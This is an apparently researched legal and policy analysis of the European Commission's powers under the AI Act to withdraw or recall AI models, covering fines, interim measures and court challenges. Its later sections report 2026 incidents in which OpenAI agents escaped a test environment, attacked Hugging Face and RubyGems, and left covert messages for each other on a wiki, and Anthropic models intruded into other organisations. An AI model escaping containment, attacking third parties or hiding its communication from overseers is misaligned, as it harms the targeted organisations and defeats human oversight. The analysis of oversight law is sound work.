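Article 5(3) does not provide for a maximum duration, a review date or a hearing. The Digital Services Act (for online platforms), the Digital Markets Act (for the largest digital companies) and Regulation 1/2003 (for the Commission's competition cases) set out similar powers in more detail. Like Article 5(3), all three require a prima facie finding of an infringement.

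| | AI models | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 5(3), Procedural Regulation | Article 70 | Article 24 | Article 8, Regulation 1/2003 |
| Who adopted it | The Commission | Parliament and Council | Parliament and Council | The Council |
| When the Commission can use it | Before it opens proceedings | During proceedings | During proceedings | The article names no stage |
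| Danger required | Serious damage to health, safety or another public interest | Serious damage to users | Serious and irreparable damage to business or end users | Serious and irreparable damage to competition |
| Duration | No limit stated | Fixed period, renewable | Fixed period, renewable | Fixed period, renewable |

Article 94 of the AI Act probably provides the missing right to a hearing. The hearing rules it applies cover "any measure, decision or order", and an interim measure is all three. The provider would therefore have the same rights as under Article 93, including a later hearing in urgent cases. The Commission could hardly argue that Article 94 does not cover powers the Commission created itself, because it would be claiming more freedom under its own rules than the Act gives it.

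The more detailed rights in the Procedural Regulation begin only when the Commission issues preliminary findings, so at this stage the provider would have to rely on the Charter to see the evidence.

The lack of an end date is harder to fix. The Commission has no duty to open proceedings after it orders an interim measure, so a model could in theory stay off the market for years without any case against its provider moving forward. The principle of proportionality would prevent the worst of this, but the provider would have to go to court to rely on it. The Commission could avoid the problem by copying competition law and ordering each measure for a fixed, renewable period, perhaps 30 days. It would then have to review the evidence before each renewal.

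### Did the Commission have the power to create Article 5(3)?

The Commission's draft, published on 12 March 2026, already contained the provision. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) described it as a power to pull a model off the market before any formal finding, and warned that advertising campaigns built on the model could suffer. CMS mentioned it in a single sentence, and Digital Watch summarised it when the consultation closed. None of the three discussed whether the Commission was allowed to create it.

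PPC Land described only one consultation response, from AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands. The association objected to the Commission's wide access to models and, citing the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter, complained that providers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The association was writing about access, but the same complaint would apply more strongly to an order that closes the whole EU market. After the consultation, the Commission barely changed the passages on interim measures that PPC Land and Digital Watch quoted.

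The arguments below about the legal basis are therefore original analysis and not a summary of an existing debate.

The case against is that the Procedural Regulation is an implementing act, which may give further detail but may not supplement or amend the law it implements, even on minor points. The Court of Justice held this in European Parliament v Commission (2014), a case about a European job-search network. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can adopt implementing acts only where a law gives it the power to do so. LexisNexis explains that these acts are meant to ensure a law is applied uniformly, while delegated acts can add to it or amend it on non-essential points.

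Neither legal basis of the Procedural Regulation fits an interim measure well. Article 92(6) of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, allows rules on the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and an order to stop selling a model is not an evaluation. Article 101(6) allows "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Article 5(3) of the Regulation applies only before those proceedings begin, so its wording puts it outside the scope of Article 101(6). It also does not safeguard the provider.

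The Commission did not explain the provision on interim measures, which is odd because it contains the most drastic power in the Procedural Regulation. Article 1 does not list interim measures among the regulation's subjects, and none of the six recitals mentions them, although one refers in general terms to requesting measures before proceedings open.

The power is also important enough that the legislature should have decided on it. In European Parliament v Council (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at the EU's sea borders because they gave border guards powers such as searching ships and detaining people. The Court held that only the legislature could grant powers that interfere so seriously with fundamental rights. Closing the EU market to a company's main product interferes with its freedom to conduct a business. This is less serious than detention, so the case supports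 a provider's argument but does not settle it.

EU legislators put interim measures in the main text of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and Article 79 of the AI Act lets national authorities take provisional measures against AI *systems*. They could have added a similar power for models in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which is dated 8 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission adopted the Procedural Regulation. The Omnibus sets out the AI Office's powers over AI systems at length because, according to recital 33, the law needed to frame certain "essential elements" of those powers. For AI systems, it leaves the Commission to fill in only matters such as limitation periods and access to the file.

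The Commission could not have used a delegated act instead, because the amended list of articles that allow delegated acts includes none of the articles on enforcement against model providers (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The Commission's best defence of Article 5(3) is that it creates no new power. Article 93 already lets the Commission stop the supply of a model, and Article 94 already lets it do so before a hearing in urgent cases. On this view, Article 5(3) only describes how the Commission will use these powers, and adds a condition in the provider's favour by requiring the Commission to identify a probable breach. The wording gives this some support, because "health", "safety requirements" and "other grounds relating to the public interest" closely follow the urgency exception in Article 18. EU courts also prefer to interpret an implementing act consistently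 with higher-ranking law.

This defence has weaknesses. It would make Article 5(3) largely redundant, because Article 5(2) already preserves the Commission's powers under Article 93. Article 93 gives the Commission no power to adopt implementing acts, and the Procedural Regulation does not name it as a legal basis. The defence also cannot justify an interim order to change a model's safeguards without an evaluation, which Article 93 requires for such an order.

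The Commission could also argue that its power to enforce the Act implies a power to order interim measures. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in Camera Care (1980), where a British camera shop wanted the Commission to protect it urgently from a manufacturer that refused to supply it. The competition rules of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court held that the Commission could order them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The Court required that the case be urgent, that the measure be temporary, and that the company have its normal procedural rights.

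In Ford (1984), however, the Court annulled an interim order because the Commission could not have imposed the same obligation in its final decision. This is a problem for Article 5(3), because a final decision under Article 101 can only impose a fine, and an interim withdrawal would go further than that. The implied power makes more sense if it belongs to Article 93, which lets the Commission end a model's supply permanently. This returns to the first defence, which treats Article 5(3) as only an urgent version of Article 93.

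The member states' support helps the Commission politically but not legally. The Procedural Regulation states that it follows the opinion of the committee of national representatives that examined the draft, but a committee cannot enlarge the powers that Parliament and the Council granted.

A court would probably not accept Article 5(3) as an independent power. It might still uphold a particular order as an urgent measure under Article 93, especially if the danger was real and the Commission had heard the provider soon afterwards. In its case against the order, the provider could argue under Article 277 of the Treaty that Article 5(3) is invalid, without having to challenge the Procedural Regulation separately.

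The uncertainty is a good reason for the Commission to avoid relying on Article 5(3) alone. Article 93 would be nearly as fast, since the Commission can postpone the hearing there too, and it would not need to show a probable breach unless a court decided that Article 93 requires one. The Commission would also avoid the question of whether it can fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure.

### Stopping the provider's own chatbot

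When a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office can also act against the chatbot as its market surveillance authority. Article 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, extends the urgency exception to such cases. These powers come from the Act itself, so the doubt about Article 5(3) does not apply to them.

Before the AI Office restricts, withdraws or recalls an AI system, it must notify the market surveillance authority of each country whose market the decision affects, an extra duty that does not apply to models. For an order covering the whole EU, that means authorities in all 27 member states. The AI Office does not need their consent, so a single message could be enough, and this should add only hours if it has the contact details ready.

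Recital 33 of the Omnibus suggests that the Office could issue an urgent order even if a provider objected that the Office must send it preliminary findings before formally establishing a breach by an AI system. The recital allows the Office to rely directly on the corrective measures in Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

An order against the chatbot would not affect customers who use the same model through its API, or companies that have built it into their own products. Such an order would help most if the danger came mainly from the public app, for instance if teenagers were receiving detailed instructions for self-harm. If attackers were using the API to break into computer networks, the Commission would still need an order against the model.

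## What happens if the provider refuses or goes to court?

If a provider ignores an order to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no other sanction against the provider of a model, such as a penalty for each day of refusal. A provider that sues the Commission must still comply with the order unless the President of the General Court, the EU court that hears companies' cases first, suspends it. In three cases brought by large technology companies, the President took 12 to 15 weeks to decide whether to suspend the order, but the President can freeze an order provisionally within days.

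### What the Commission can fine, and how much

Article 101 of the Act, in the European Commission's text, lists four kinds of conduct:

- **Breaking the Act.** The provider infringed one of the "relevant provisions", for example its duty to mitigate systemic risks.
- **Withholding information.** The provider ignored a request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
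- **Refusing a measure.** The provider did not comply with a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, such as a withdrawal.
- **Refusing access.** The provider did not let the Commission into the model for an evaluation.

Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing to answer an information request is enough by itself for a fine. A provider that refuses therefore risks one even if its model turns out to be harmless.

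The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An open refusal is intentional. It would be harder to fine a company that took its weights off the download page on time but could not get back the copies people already had. The Commission would have to show that the company had been careless, for example by never telling users to delete their copies.

The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any company with turnover above €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so its ceiling would be about $12.1 billion, or €10.7 billion at that year's average exchange rate. The revenue figure is very reliable because Alphabet publishes audited accounts. This ceiling applies only to a fine adopted in 2026, because it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year.

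The same calculation is much less reliable for OpenAI or Anthropic because press reports usually give their "annualised" revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this can be far more than it earned in the preceding financial year, so using it would overstate the ceiling.

It's also uncertain whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", while the penalty rules for AI systems refer to an "undertaking", which in EU competition law means the whole corporate group. The difference matters little for Google, which earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue, but a group that kept its AI laboratory in a separate company with few sales could argue for a much lower maximum fine.

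When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. The fine must also be proportionate. Orrick notes that in competition cases the Commission generally raises a fine by 10% to 30% for behaviour it considers aggravating, which gives a rough idea of how much obstruction might add.

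Fines on technology companies have stayed far below the legal maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A provider would therefore probably not expect to pay the full 3%.

Even the maximum fine might not make refusal unprofitable. Three percent of annual worldwide turnover is about eleven days of sales. If a company sold little besides its AI model and made a fifth of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine would equal about eight weeks of EU sales. Such a company could lose more revenue by obeying a six-month withdrawal than by ignoring it and paying the fine. The Commission could then issue a new order and fine the company separately for disobeying it. In competition cases, the EU courts have applied the ceiling on fines to each infringement separately. The provider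 would no doubt object that it was being fined twice for a single refusal.

### From a refusal to a fine

The Commission cannot fine the provider for ignoring an order until the deadline in the order has passed. The steps after that come from Article 101 and the European Commission's Procedural Regulation:

1. The Commission opens proceedings for a fine.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings. If the refusal is open and nobody disputes the facts, it could write these in an estimated one to two weeks.
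3. The provider has at least 21 days, a legal minimum, to answer.
4. The Commission considers the answer and either adopts the fine or closes the proceedings by decision. Two to four weeks is a reasonable estimate.

In total, it would take about six to ten weeks to get from the refusal to the fine, but it could take much longer because the last three steps have no legal time limit. The Commission would have more to prove if the provider claimed to have complied. For example, the provider might have blocked EU customers, but some still got in through foreign accounts.

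The Commission can fine the provider without the consent of the AI Board or the member states, and only has to inform the Board "as appropriate". But a fine is poorly suited to an emergency, because the model could stay on sale throughout those six to ten weeks.

### Can the Commission fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure?

Article 101 does not list failure to comply with an interim measure under Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation. It covers measures requested "under Article 93", and an interim measure is a different kind of order, set out in a different law.

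The EU's Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act and competition regulation (Regulation 1/2003) each expressly allow a fine for disobeying an interim measure. The AI Act does not, because the Commission added interim measures later, in a regulation that cannot extend the Act's list of fines.

The Commission's best argument would be that the provider broke its duty to cooperate under Article 53(3) and so infringed a "relevant provision". However, the Court of Justice held in Könecke (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A general duty to cooperate is a weak basis for a fine of several billion euros. The argument also fails if Article 5(3) is invalid.

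The Commission could still fine the provider for the breach that justified the interim measure, but it would have to prove that breach fully. The Commission could avoid the problem by also citing Article 93 in the order.

### Why there is no daily penalty

The Act provides no periodic penalty payments for model providers, although a few isolated words in it suggest otherwise. A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for every day it disobeys. It would suit an emergency much better than a single fine, because the amount grows until the company complies.

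Article 101 opens by giving the Commission the power to impose fines only, and the clause on the courts' powers also mentions only fines. The passage on calculating the amount refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but the article sets no maximum for a daily payment and no date from which one would start.

Articles 10 and 11 of the Procedural Regulation mention periodic penalty payments, but they only set time limits for imposing and collecting penalties and do not give the Commission the power to impose such payments. The drafters probably copied the phrase from the Digital Services Act, which has very similar wording and does provide for daily payments.

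The Digital Omnibus (on EUR-Lex) recently added Article 75c to the Act, with detailed rules on daily payments for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but it did not fill the gap in Article 101. A court would probably see this difference as deliberate, or at least as one that only the legislators could remove.

As a result, the AI Office has stronger tools against a company's chatbot than against the model behind it:

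| Tool | Order against a model | Order against the provider's own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Single fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Daily penalty | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Disputed | Yes |
| Inspection of premises in the EU | No | Yes, and officials may seal them |
| Blocking a website or app | No | Yes, as a last resort against a serious risk |

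Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office can use daily penalty payments to enforce corrective actions such as a withdrawal. The limit is 5%, presumably of an average day's turnover, though the wording is clumsy. For Alphabet, that would be about $55 million a day. At the maximum rate, the payments would exceed the largest possible single fine after 219 days, whatever the company's size.

The Commission would take a risk if it used the chatbot penalty to force a provider to stop selling the model through its API as well. Recital 33 of the Omnibus warns the AI Office not to get around the limits of one power by relying on a related one, and EU courts can annul a decision if an authority used its power for a purpose other than the intended one. The Commission could lawfully use the payments only to make the provider obey the order about the chatbot.

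### A provider with no staff or servers in the EU

Most of the largest American providers have subsidiaries in the EU, often in Ireland, so the Commission would have staff to contact and assets from which to collect fines. Enforcement is much harder against a company that sells access from abroad and has no staff or assets in the EU.

*Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* lets the AI Office deal with a foreign provider's representative in the EU in addition to the provider or instead of it. This makes it hard for the provider to claim that it never heard of an order.

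The representative cannot switch off the model, and Article 101 allows fines only against providers. The representative must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why. The Commission may therefore lose its contact in the EU if the provider refuses an order. The representative's explanation would be useful evidence, and a provider that went on selling its model without a representative would be breaking the Act in another way.

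Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission can enforce a fine in any member state without first winning a case in a national court. Bailiffs, following national procedure, could seize the provider's EU bank accounts and probably also money that EU customers owe it. The Commission has five years from the day the fine becomes final to collect it.

The Commission has no power to enforce its fines outside the EU. American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines, and Chinese courts are unlikely to be more willing. If a provider has no assets in the EU and takes payment only through foreign accounts, the fine may go unpaid.

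National authorities cannot ban a model themselves, though they supervise most products that contain one. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. This process is too slow for an emergency and depends on the provider that is already refusing to cooperate.

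Article 75 also obliges national authorities to help the AI Office use its powers, including with "other enforcement measures" in their territory. The Commission might rely on this to ask them for help with an order against a model. But the article's title and most of its content concern AI systems, so a national authority could reasonably doubt that it has any powers it could use against a model.

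The Commission usually cannot use Article 93 against a company in the EU that only resells access to another company's model. The Act defines distributors and importers only for AI systems, so national authorities' powers over distributors and importers do not clearly cover a firm selling access to a model that is not part of one. A business that only uses the model does not break any rule by continuing to use it after a withdrawal, as long as its own use is lawful.

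Even if the provider refused to withdraw the model, most European firms would probably stop using it quite soon. Few banks or hospitals would want to explain to their own regulators why they were still using a model the Commission had ordered off the market. Cloud companies that host the model would have the same worry, and they often have other business with the EU institutions. The Commission could publish the order and write to the main resellers, which might achieve more in a week than a fine would in three months.

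**Blocking the website** is probably the most effective tool against a foreign provider, but it works only against AI systems, not models. If a company runs a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office has the powers in Article 14(4) of the Market Surveillance Regulation. When nothing else can eliminate a serious risk, it can demand that the company remove content from an online interface or display a warning there. If the company ignores the demand, the AI Office can require internet service providers to restrict access to the interface.

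The definition of "online interface" on EUR-Lex includes websites and apps that give end users access to a company's products. A public chatbot clearly fits. An API fits less well, because its customers are mostly other companies whose software sends requests to it. Determined users could get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

Approved consumer organisations could ask a national court for an injunction against a provider, and some national courts can order daily payments if the provider disobeys. The AI Act adds itself to the list of laws that these organisations can enforce through collective lawsuits under Directive (EU) 2020/1828, and the Omnibus brought that provision forward to 27 July 2026. The organisation would have to show harm to consumers in general. It is unclear how far a national court could restrict a model, given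 the Commission's exclusive competence.

None of these routes lets the EU shut down a server in another country. The Commission can make a foreign model harder to buy in Europe and more awkward for European firms to use. If the provider has published the weights and has no assets in the EU, the Commission can do very little.

### How a provider can challenge an order

A provider that receives an order can ask the General Court to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty. The provider has two months from the day the Commission notifies it of the order, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If the Commission notified an order on Monday 12 October 2026, the provider would have until Tuesday 22 December. Either side can appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

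A provider that is thinking of ignoring the order should still challenge it in court before this deadline. After that, the order is final, and the provider probably could not argue that it was unlawful when contesting a fine for ignoring it. Other firms, such as a company that built its product on the model, can also sue, but only if the order affects them directly and in a way that sets them apart from everyone else, and most would fail that test.

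The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It can annul all or part of an order under Article 93, but cannot replace it with a milder one. A provider cannot use a lawsuit over a fine to outlast the Commission's time limit for imposing penalties, because that limit is paused while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

### When the court can suspend an order

Under Article 278 of the Treaty, an action for annulment has no suspensory effect, so the provider has to obey the order while the case continues. It can ask the President of the General Court to suspend the order in the meantime. The President will do so only if the provider meets all three conditions:

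- **A serious argument.** The action must not look hopeless at first sight. The dispute over whether the Commission can withdraw a model without evaluating it would probably be enough, and an order based only on Article 5(3) would be an even easier target.
- **Urgency.** Without a suspension, the provider would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- **Balance of interests.** The provider's interest in suspension must outweigh the public interest in the order.

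Many applications fail on urgency. The courts do not normally treat lost money as irreparable, because a company can claim damages later. They make exceptions if the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position. Google would find it very hard to show either, even if it lost a year of EU sales of one model. A smaller European developer that earns most of its income in the EU would have a much better chance.

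The balance of interests would also favour the Commission if the order concerned a real danger. In Pfizer Animal Health (1999), a drug company asked the court's President to suspend an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU had imposed the ban because this use of the antibiotic might make human infections harder to treat. The President refused, putting public health ahead of the company's economic interests even though the science was disputed. The case is probably the closest precedent for a provider that denies its model is dangerous.

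Three technology companies have tested the procedure in recent years:

| Company and decision | Went to court | Ruling on suspension | Judgment of the General Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: demand for internal documents in a competition case | 15 July 2020 | 29 October 2020, partly granted (106 days) | May 2023, company lost |
| Amazon: classification as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act | Early July 2023 | 27 September 2023, partly granted (12 weeks) | November 2025, company lost |
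| ByteDance: classification of TikTok's owner as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act | 16 November 2023 | 9 February 2024, refused (85 days) | July 2024, company lost |

Amazon won a suspension of only one duty, which was to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice cancelled the suspension, partly because it could have delayed the law's aims for years. ByteDance argued that it would have to reveal confidential information about how TikTok profiles its users, but did not convince the President that this was a real risk. ByteDance's main case took only eight months because the court used an expedited procedure, and a provider shut out of the EU market would surely ask for the same procedure.

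None of these companies had lost the right to sell a product, so a provider facing a withdrawal might get a decision sooner. It could also ask the President to suspend the order provisionally, before the Commission has replied. The President did this for Facebook on 24 July 2020, nine days after the company filed, and the suspension lasted until the President's full ruling in October. A provider with its papers ready could file within a day or two of the order, so in the worst case for the Commission, an emergency withdrawal could be suspended in less than two weeks. That is much less likely if people are in danger, because the President would have to weigh their safety against a loss of sales.

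The Commission sometimes voluntarily delays enforcement while the President considers a request for suspension. In 2004 it waited for the President's ruling before enforcing its main demands on Microsoft, including a version of Windows without a media player. The President rejected Microsoft's request after 180 days. The Commission could not sensibly do the same with an emergency order, since waiting would suggest that the order was not urgent.

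## How has the Commission used these powers since August 2026?

The Commission has not yet ordered any provider to restrict or recall a model. In its first four months with enforcement powers, it sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, then sent a second set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. By 4 December 2026 it had not announced an evaluation, proceedings for a fine, an interim measure or a request under Article 93. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

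### July and August: the attacks and the first requests

The incident behind most of this activity happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The agents had broken out of OpenAI's test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into three other organisations.

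Sources disagree about when the Commission first used these powers. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not seem to have published the date, but press coverage rules out 29 August. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported them that day, and said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week.

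The mistake probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates it to the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The first requests therefore almost certainly went out on Monday 24 August, 22 days after the powers began.

The questions were a general check on the industry rather than a response to the attacks. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about security, and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data. Some of the companies were Chinese. The security questions covered external testing and monitoring models after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside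 experts should test a model.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91 does not provide for voluntary requests about models, so the title probably did not make a reply optional. The title was still unhelpful, because a provider that ignored the request could cite it in its defence.

### September: the Commission mentions recall

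On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, to leave messages for each other. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that two days later the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. If this counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code of practice gave OpenAI five days to report it. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that deadline.

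Regnier made the Commission's most direct public reference to its strongest power on 11 September, 40 days after the powers began. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, he said that in extreme cases, where necessary, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He added that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control.

Cornelißen calls this a threat and points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. But Regnier was mostly describing Article 93 to a journalist who asked what the Act allowed. He didn't name a model, set a deadline or say that the Commission was preparing an order.

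By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whereas in the spring the Commission had been unable to say whether it would get access to Claude Mythos. Nothing suggests that ENISA's tests were an evaluation under Article 92, but their results could help the AI Office carry one out faster.

### October: Virkkunen's two speeches

On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. The European Commission's page on the panel also lists as subjects whether developers can still monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Neither the page nor any press report mentions a qualified alert.

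Virkkunen opened the meeting and, according to Punto Informatico, spoke of incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that test models. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests, which the Commission had not confirmed before. Virkkunen suggested that some of the industry's warnings about human extinction might be marketing, but said a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

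On 14 October, she told the International AI Summit in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. That matches the Commission's stated preference for trying informal talks first.

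### November and December: questions about the incidents themselves

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach to October, and Euronews also linked the earlier requests to the two summer incidents in its 14 October report. Virkkunen's account is better evidence because she distinguished the two rounds herself. The first covered how companies secured, tested and monitored their models, and the second covered what had gone wrong.

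The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have the full picture. Companies had sent incident reports, but they did not always know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Incident reports should be the fastest source of evidence for an emergency order, so these gaps are a serious weakness. Cornelißen gives an example of an incident that took months to become public. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, in May, and researchers made the attack public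 only on 11 September.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), an article on the small French technology site KultureGeek. Ten days later, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission was therefore probably not evaluating either company's models at that time. It could have been evaluating another company's model without saying so, because the Act does not oblige it to announce evaluations.

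The AI Board met on 18 November, and Uuk reports that the next meeting is due in early March 2027. If an emergency arose in December, the AI Office would have to consult the Board in writing, because the next meeting would be about three months away.

The proceedings that Bloomberg describes would probably be the first step towards a fine rather than a withdrawal, and opening them could prevent the Commission from using an interim measure. The companies would surely contest a fine for the summer's attacks by arguing that the Act's article on fines, which took effect only on 2 August 2026, does not apply to earlier conduct, even though the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks already applied in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that their risk assessment was still inadequate after 2 August.

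### What the day count says about speed

All the intervals below are observed, though the date of the companies' replies rests on a single weak source.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| End of the attack on Hugging Face, 13 July | First requests for information, 24 August | 42 |
| Start of the Commission's powers, 2 August | First requests for information, 24 August | 22 |
| First requests for information, 24 August | Specific questions about the incidents, 6 November | 74 |
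| Specific questions, 6 November | Replies, 24 November | 18 |
| End of the attack on Hugging Face, 13 July | Specific questions, 6 November | 116 |
| Start of the Commission's powers, 2 August | Bloomberg's report, 4 December, with no proceedings open | 124 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how the Commission would handle an emergency, even though they look terrible for a regulator that may one day have to stop a model within days. The Commission never treated this case as an emergency. The attack on Hugging Face had ended three weeks before the powers began, and the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies. Nobody has reported that it considered an order and then took too long to adopt it.

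The count does give some indication of how long the Commission takes to find out what happened. It could have sent OpenAI specific questions about Hugging Face on 3 August, the first working day with its new powers. Instead it began with a broad survey of the industry, and 116 days after the attack it was still asking how many incidents there had been. A provider that disputed the facts could easily challenge an order based on so little knowledge.

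The 18 days for the replies are more useful because they are the first observed figure for how long a large provider takes to answer detailed questions about an incident. They fit the estimate of two to four weeks for an ordinary request. The Commission could set a much shorter deadline in an emergency, but it has not yet done so publicly. Virkkunen has also warned that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that testing them takes expertise and time, which suggests that the estimate of two to four weeks for an urgent evaluation may be optimistic.

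### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The attacks on Hugging Face and on the three organisations in Anthropic's case all came from models being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses the disputed question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

Lawyers who think the Act does not cover unreleased models rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they are placed on the market. On this view, an unreleased model remains outside the Act whatever it does during a test.

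A Commission official gave a different answer, which Punto Informatico reproduces in Italian. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This rule is hard to find in the text. The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, and attacking a company is not the same as supplying it with a model. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing an AI *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An accidental escape is not such a test. The factual claim was also premature, since the Commission was still asking three weeks later which incidents had happened in Europe.

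The Commission has better arguments than the one its official used:

- **The wording of Article 55.** Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale or use. Those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.
- **The duty to notify.** Providers often have to notify the Commission of a very large model before they have finished training it, so the Act already imposes duties concerning models that nobody can buy.
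- **The notion of a model.** Under the Commission's guidelines, a version in the laboratory belongs to a model that is already on the market if an earlier version from the same pre-training run is on sale in the EU. The exemption then no longer fits.

Bloomberg's sources made an argument close to the first of these, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Their claim is broader than the official's because, under it, the provider would be responsible for a badly secured test even if the model never got out.

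The lawyers could answer that "development" refers to models that do reach the market, and that the guidelines don't bind anyone. A court would probably look closely at which models were involved, because the exemption applies only before a model is placed on the market. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's intrusions involved Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as an internal model. If one of them was already on sale in the EU when it was tested, the exemption cannot cover it.

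### What each reading would mean for an emergency order

The dispute matters less for a model that is on sale and more for one that is not.

| Situation | If the exemption covers all testing before release | If the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model, still contained | No order | No order |
| Unreleased model that has escaped | No order | Order possible, but there is no supply to stop |
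| Model on sale in the EU that escaped during a test | Order possible against the model on sale | Order possible against the model on sale |

In the second situation, the Commission could do very little with the power that the official's reading gives it. Nobody can withdraw a product that was never sold, and even a recall assumes that someone outside the company has received the model.

An order to stop the tests, cut the agents' internet access or hand over the logs would fit the danger much better. But it would be either a mitigation measure, which Article 93 allows only after an evaluation, or an interim measure, whose legal basis is doubtful. The company's servers would probably also be in the United States, beyond the reach of EU enforcement. The Commission would therefore depend on the company to shut down its own agents, which the company would normally want to do anyway.

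The consequence is more serious for models that a provider plans to release with downloadable weights, which the Commission would do best to stop before release. If testing before release is exempt, the Commission cannot order the provider to hold the model back, even if it knows that the model is dangerous. The official's reading doesn't help, because a model that is still in the laboratory has not escaped. The Commission would have to argue that an earlier version from the same pre-training run is already on the market, which it cannot do for a provider's first model from a new run.

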